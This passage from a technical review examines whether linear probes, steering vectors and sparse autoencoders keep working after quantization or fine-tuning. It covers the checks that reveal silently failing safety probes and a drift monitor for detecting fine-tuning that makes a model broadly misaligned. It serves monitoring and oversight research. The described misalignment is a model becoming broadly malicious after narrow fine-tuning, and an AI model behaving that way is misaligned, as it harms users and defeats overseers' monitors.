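This happens because the fit depends mostly on directions in which activations on ordinary text vary a lot. The top quarter of directions held 97% of the variance in the SQuAD activations. Predicting the rest accurately reduces the error only slightly, so ridge regression shrinks them toward zero. It shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. But 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 40% of the math probe's lay outside the top quarter.

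Suppose two coordinates both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. A difference-of-means probe has weights 1 and 3 and separates the classes by 3.2 standard deviations. If the map shrinks the second coordinate to a seventh of its size, the probe's second weight is effectively 0.43. The separation falls to 2.1 standard deviations, and the AUC falls from 0.987 to 0.931. A rotation preserves the relative scale of the coordinates, even if it predicts individual activations less accurately.

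The measured AUC differences are modest, at 0.014 to 0.039. They may be even smaller for an update to the same model, because the new activations should predict the old ones better, leaving less reason for shrinkage. Even so, a close fit to unlabeled activations isn't enough on its own to justify choosing a map.

### Carrying steering vectors

A steering vector needs a map in the opposite direction from a probe. The probe reads new activations, so A has to carry them back to the old coordinates. The steering vector changes new activations, so a map B from old to new has to carry the vector forward:

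w′ = Aᵀw and v′ = Bv

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) derive both rules in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. As with the corrections for quantized models, the two rules agree if A is a rotation and B is its inverse, but they generally differ for other maps.

If the map also adds a constant vector to every activation, that constant should be left out when carrying over a steering vector v, because v is a difference between activations and the constant cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless includes the constant in its formula for carried vectors, which adds the same offset to every carried vector, whatever the concept.

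Sadeghi and Becker transferred truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using ridge maps fitted on neutral text. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector. In 11 of the 12 cases, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe did.

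AUC and steering effect are different measures, so the shares that the probes and steering vectors kept aren't strictly comparable. The probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and in 9 of the 12 cases this was still a larger share than the steering vectors kept of their effect. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge may explain part of the steering loss.

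Earlier work also found that learned maps can transfer steering between models, though not reliably. According to Bakker and Louizos, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering interventions by fitting a separate map for each pair of models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used vectors from Gemma-2-2B to steer Gemma-2-9B toward answering in other languages. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others.

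*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map without running any prompts. It uses the vectors that each model multiplies with its final activation to score possible next tokens. In most cases, steering vectors carried over from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models affected the 8B model much as its own did.

Alpman and Altun studied only probes because their early attempts to write rotated activations or weights back into a model had failed the criteria they set in advance. A map can correct a vector's direction, but not a change in how later layers respond to that vector. These experiments all moved vectors between separately trained models, so they don't directly show how well the method would work after fine-tuning.

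### Carrying a sparse dictionary

An SAE needs both maps, because its encoder reads activations and its decoder writes them. Ignoring constant terms, the encoder becomes W_enc·A and the decoder becomes B·W_dec. Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B this way, training the two maps to invert each other as closely as possible. The transferred SAEs left 21% to 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained, clearly more than SAEs trained on that model. This is partly because the smaller model has a narrower residual stream, so its features can't cover every dimension of the larger one. An update that keeps the same width doesn't have this limitation.

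Training an SAE requires no labels, so replacing one mainly takes computation. Chen and colleagues found that starting from an SAE carried over from another model can reduce that computation. Between two small Pythia models, this approach reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the maps.

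## Which checks reveal a tool that has stopped working?

For a probe, the most useful check that needs no new labels is to score stored benign prompts with the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this caught more than 90% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved. It can't show whether the probe still catches harmful prompts, so an operator also needs to test the probe on labeled prompts. For a steering vector, the only direct test is to steer the updated model with it.

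### Why the failure is silent

A frozen tool raises no error after most updates, because the activations keep their length. An SAE's features also keep their old labels.

A classifier that has stopped working can still give high-confidence scores, because logistic regression turns any score far from zero into a probability near 0 or 1. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this failure by adding noise to the activations that frozen toxicity classifiers read. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

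That experiment shows what a silent failure looks like, but not how often real updates cause one. Sahoo and colleagues say the noise turns an activation by about 1°. By their formula, though, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, which gives it a length of about 0.6. Adding it to an activation of length 1 turns that activation by about 31°.

### Signals that can mislead

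| Signal that looks fine | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | A rotated residual stream, or blurred SAE features |
| Benchmark accuracy | The same failures, and changes in refusal |
| Similarity of old and new activations | A small change along the probe's direction |
| Cosine between old and new vectors | Changes in later layers, in activation size or in the threshold |
| AUC | A shift or rescaling of all scores |
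| Average confidence | Confident errors |

Text quality is a weak guide to what happens inside a model. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models. Generated text didn't reveal which version had produced it, but a linear classifier on the activations identified the version almost perfectly from the first quantized layer. According to Varshney, Sahil Kadadekar found that INT4 quantization lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points even though output quality held.

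Checking the overall similarity between activations can also miss a problem with a probe. When Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure (linear CKA, where 1 is a perfect match) was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the probe's false positive rate roughly tripled.

Using constructed scores, Varshney showed that a shift can leave AUC unchanged while cutting accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%.

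A check can also be too sensitive. The classifier in *Anosognosia in LLMs* easily recognized GPTQ models, yet GPTQ rarely damaged the probes in Duan's benchmark much. An operator who rejected every update that detectably changed the activations would reject many harmless ones.

### Checks in order of cost

| Check | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record of the tool's conditions | Wrong weights, layer, site, template or number format | Engineering inference |
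| Reference prompts with saved activations | Rotation, rescaling, or the wrong layer or token | Published for detecting changed models; inference for diagnosing tools |
| Scores on stored benign prompts | A threshold in the wrong place | Published |
| SAE reconstruction error and number of active features | A dictionary that no longer fits | Published, but weak evidence about single features |
| Labeled test at the working threshold | Lost recall | Published, with standard sample-size formulas |
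| Newly trained probe | Whether the information moved or disappeared | Published |
| Steering at several strengths, with controls | Lost effect and side effects | Published, except for the random-vector comparison after an update |

The order of the checks is an engineering judgment, since none of these studies ran the whole sequence on one update. The first two checks mainly catch setup mistakes, which it makes sense to rule out before paying for labels.

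### The stored record and reference prompts

The record should cover every condition the tool depends on, including its threshold or steering strength. A hash of the weight files (a short code computed from their contents) shows whether the weights have changed. It also helps to store the exact token numbers of one fully formatted prompt. Two of the chat-model updates in Shire and Kim's study changed the default system text, and comparing token numbers would have revealed this immediately.

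The record for an SAE should include whether the user or the software applies the scaling. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns that the usual software call for Llama Scope SAEs runs on unscaled activations unless the user has folded the scale into the SAE's weights.

An operator can test the whole setup at once by saving the old model's activations on a fixed set of reference prompts and comparing them with the new model's. Saving one activation vector per prompt at 16-bit precision takes less than 1 MB for 100 prompts at one layer of width 4,096.

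Similar methods check whether a hosting company runs the model it claims to run. *DiFR* (2025) compresses activations with a random projection and compares the results. *TOPLOC* (2025) compares hashed activations and could detect a changed model, system prompt or numerical precision. Comparing saved activations can reveal a change, but it doesn't test whether the change broke a probe.

Comparing a model's outputs with those of a reference model can miss small changes. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) compares summaries released by the provider with reference summaries from the 16-bit model. This method reliably detected INT8 versions of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen-1.5B, it detected only 4% to 45% of INT8 cases at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the kind of text.

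A check should allow some difference between runs. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B weights on two types of GPU and found identical activations at only 1 of 17 layers, yet the probe's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. An operator should therefore rerun the old model a few times on each type of hardware in use to learn how much difference is normal.

The pattern of differences can suggest a cause. The following guide is inferred from how the tools work, and no study has tested it:

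| Pattern on the reference prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Cosines near zero, but the same lengths and the same outputs | The quantizer rotated the residual stream |
| A better match with the saved activations of a neighboring layer | A layer-counting error |
| All activations longer or shorter by the same factor | Missing or extra scaling |
| A match on raw text but not on formatted chats | A changed template |
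| Small differences with no clear pattern | Rounding or different hardware |

For a probe, the operator can also fit a straight line that predicts each new score from the old one:

s′ ≈ a + k·s

The update has mainly shifted the scores if k is near 1, a isn't zero, and the points lie close to the line. A k well below 1 with a lot of scatter suggests the probe now picks up less of the signal. Varshney recommends this comparison because the two problems need different repairs. On the constructed data, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal.

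### Benign prompts at the old threshold

Shire and Kim kept the 1,000 benign prompts that had set the threshold T and scored them again after each update. The obvious check is to count how many now reach T. Their alternative estimates the change from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it:

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

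Suppose the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and T is 2.33, so 1% of benign prompts reach it. If the update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.2, about 4.6% reach it, and G is about 4.6. If the update raised only the mean, 2.1% would reach it.

The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, while the count depends on the ten or so highest, but the estimate assumes a bell curve, which may not fit the highest scores. The two did about equally well on 156 combinations of update and layer. "Damaged" means that the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or at least halved.

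| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, so it also flagged almost half of the harmless changes. The AUC rule, which uses Duan's criteria, missed nearly everything.

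All 156 combinations come from seven model updates, so the percentages could be quite different for other models. For the change from the base Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, the estimate missed about two thirds of the few damaged layers.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can set a new threshold on the same stored prompts. This brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine cases that Shire and Kim tested. It doesn't always restore recall. After the update from the base Mistral-7B to its chat version, recall at the new threshold was 35%, compared with 40% before the update.

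This check is still needed after realignment. The false-positive rate at the old threshold differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases with a rotation map, and in all 27 with a ridge regression map.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored benign prompts, because it can change along with the model. Shire and Kim simulated a deployer using live traffic to adjust the threshold while harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of that traffic. The new threshold was far too high, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

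The stored prompts should also include harmless ones that sound alarming. After the same Mistral update, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5% before the update.

### How many prompts a test needs

With 1,000 benign prompts and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the expected number of false alarms is ten, and any count from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable. An operator who investigates at 17 or more false alarms would do so about 3% of the time if the true rate were still 1%, and about 78% of the time if it had doubled.

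A probe that has become too permissive is harder to detect. If the rate has halved, the expected count is five, and an alarm at four or fewer would catch the change only about 44% of the time. Scoring the same prompts before and after the update helps, because much of the luck in choosing prompts then affects both counts.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for the smallest number of independent benign examples, m, that can support a threshold with a maximum false-positive rate of α:

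m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For δ = 5%, this gives 59 examples for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. These are bare minimums, because the threshold then has to sit at the highest benign score and may catch very few harmful cases.

The examples must also be independent. Ten attempts by an AI agent at one task aren't ten independent samples. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts. If each of the ten attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the task has about a 40% chance of at least one.

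To test recall, the operator needs harmful prompts. Suppose recall was 90% and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with the usual 5% significance level. With separate samples for the old and new models, the number of harmful prompts needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.9·0.1 + 0.8·0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

or roughly 200. With only 50 per model, the chance of detecting the fall would be less than 30%.

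Testing both models on the same prompts usually takes fewer prompts than testing each on a separate set, because only the prompts on which the results differ carry information about the change. If 12% of all prompts are ones the probe used to catch but now misses, and 2% are ones it used to miss but now catches, about 110 prompts are enough. If the net drop is the same 10 percentage points but the probe catches none that it used to miss, about 76 are enough. Using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed if the old and new results are unrelated.

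The test should use the operator's actual threshold. In Shire and Kim's main comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved in 11 of 18 cases with a 1% target, but in only 6 of 18 with a 5% target.

The operator should also run this test before the update, because the tool may have been poor from the start. In an experiment with no model update, one of Gao's probes had an AUC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

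### Dictionaries and newly trained probes

For an SAE, the operator can compare the reconstruction error, the average number of active features and the share of features that never fire with their values on the old model. A large change in any of these would have exposed the complete failure on Gemma v1 2B. The comparison is only meaningful for the same SAE, because the values can also differ between SAEs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* measured about 1,500 active features per token with Llama Scope SAEs and 50 with a set made for Qwen models.

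Normal values don't show that a particular feature has survived. Someone who relies on one feature should compare its values on the same text before and after the update, and read some of the passages on which it now fires. Checking a rare feature takes a lot of text, because one that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would fire only about ten times in 100,000 tokens.

When a frozen probe fails its labeled test, training a new probe shows how much a repair could recover. If the new probe does well, the information is still there and realignment or retraining should help. If it also does badly, the operator may need to probe another layer or token position, as with the template-token probes of Cao and colleagues.

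The comparison has to include the false-positive rate at the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's study, training a new probe typically changed AUC by less than 0.01, even where the old threshold was far off. Comparing only the AUCs would have missed the threshold problem.

### Checks for steering vectors

A dose-response curve on the updated model shows whether the old steering vector still works and whether its old strength is still suitable. The operator steers at several strengths, including zero, and measures the intended behavior and the share of broken answers at each. Testing only the old strength could make a good vector look useless, for example if the activations had become much larger.

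Random vectors of the same length are a useful control for a stored steering vector. Adding any sufficiently large vector can disrupt a model, which may then refuse less or give shorter answers for reasons unrelated to the concept. A stored vector that is no better than random would have only a 5% chance of beating all of 19 random vectors. None of the steering studies discussed here used this comparison to test a stored vector after an update, so the recommendation is an inference from ordinary experimental practice.

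The side-effect test should cover tasks that the vector isn't meant to change, and it must be able to detect damage, unlike the multiple-choice test that Bhandari and Wade abandoned.

A further test asks whether the model still needs the direction to produce the behavior. It removes the direction from the activations during generation,

h → h − (v·h)v

where v has length one, and measures how much the behavior declines. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did this when they blocked the refusal direction. A vector can pass a steering test and fail this one, since a strong push along a merely correlated direction may still change the behavior.

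One small independent experiment, on refusal and sycophancy in four model families, found cases of this. In Gemma-2, a difference-of-means direction could detect and steer refusal, but removing it didn't reduce refusal, while removing a direction found by logistic regression did. This evidence is suggestive at most. Later layers may restore what the test removed, and a probe can detect harmful requests without reading a direction the model needs to refuse them.

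### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes may not be able to test all of them after every update. Duan therefore trained predictors to estimate how much AUC each frozen probe would lose, before anyone ran it on the updated model. The inputs were:

- the model, the kind of update, the layer and what the probe detects;
- the probe's AUC, recall and calibration error on the original model;
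- geometric measurements, such as the length of the probe's weight vector and the distance between the class averages.

Duan compared the predictors with eight lookup tables. Each table predicts a case's loss as the average loss of similar cases, such as those with the same update and layer. The scores below are Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the losses, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

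| What the predictor had not seen in training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 updates | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One of the four kinds of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One of the six update families | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The last row matters most to an operator with a different model, but the gain there is small and missed the 0.05 minimum that Duan had set for success. The other three gains met it. There were only two models, so each predictor had to learn from one and rank the losses on the other.

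The gains for new updates and new families are probably overstated. Merged and run-time LoRA produced almost identical results, but the benchmark counts them as separate updates and separate families, so when the test left out one, the other was still in the training data. The predictors could use it because their inputs included the purpose of the fine-tuning, which the lookup tables didn't have.

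Ranking probes by predicted risk could still save work. Duan reports that when an operator can recheck only 30% of cases, the predictor catches up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives, a lookup table and random choice. Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". A lookup table already ranks the risks fairly well, so most operators could start with one.

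### Drift along old directions as a warning

Researchers can also use a stored direction to measure how the model itself is changing. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to detect when narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious, the problem the OpenAI team studied in GPT-4o.

They extracted seven directions from each original chat model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each was a difference of means between activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait and system prompts that opposed it. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured the drift along each direction:

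Δₜ = dₜ·(h̄′ − h̄)

Here dₜ is the unit-length direction for trait t, and h̄ and h̄′ are the average activations before fine-tuning and now. For each model, they trained a random forest on four fine-tuning datasets to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if that share was above 6%.

The method was tested on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three other datasets. For the alternatives, the table gives the results of the best predictor.

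| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total length of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The random forest missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions, and 36.9% when it used seven directions for unrelated traits such as humor and formality. The choice of directions therefore mattered, which suggests that directions from the original model can remain informative through light fine-tuning. But they didn't have to keep exactly their old meaning, because the random forest learned how to interpret each pattern of drift from runs with known results.

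The method gave little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm went off before the behavior crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. It is mainly useful for deciding when to run a more demanding behavioral test.

Drift alone doesn't mean that something is wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless answers to the same questions, the drift in Llama was 72% as large as with dangerous answers. The misaligned share never exceeded 0.5%, and the pattern across the seven directions still mostly separated the two cases. A rise in an old probe's average score doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong either.

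The monitor also needs recalibration when conditions change. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when models were fully fine-tuned instead of trained with LoRA. A random forest trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16% after retraining on that model's own runs. Recalibration didn't restore reliable detection when the starting model was already misaligned.
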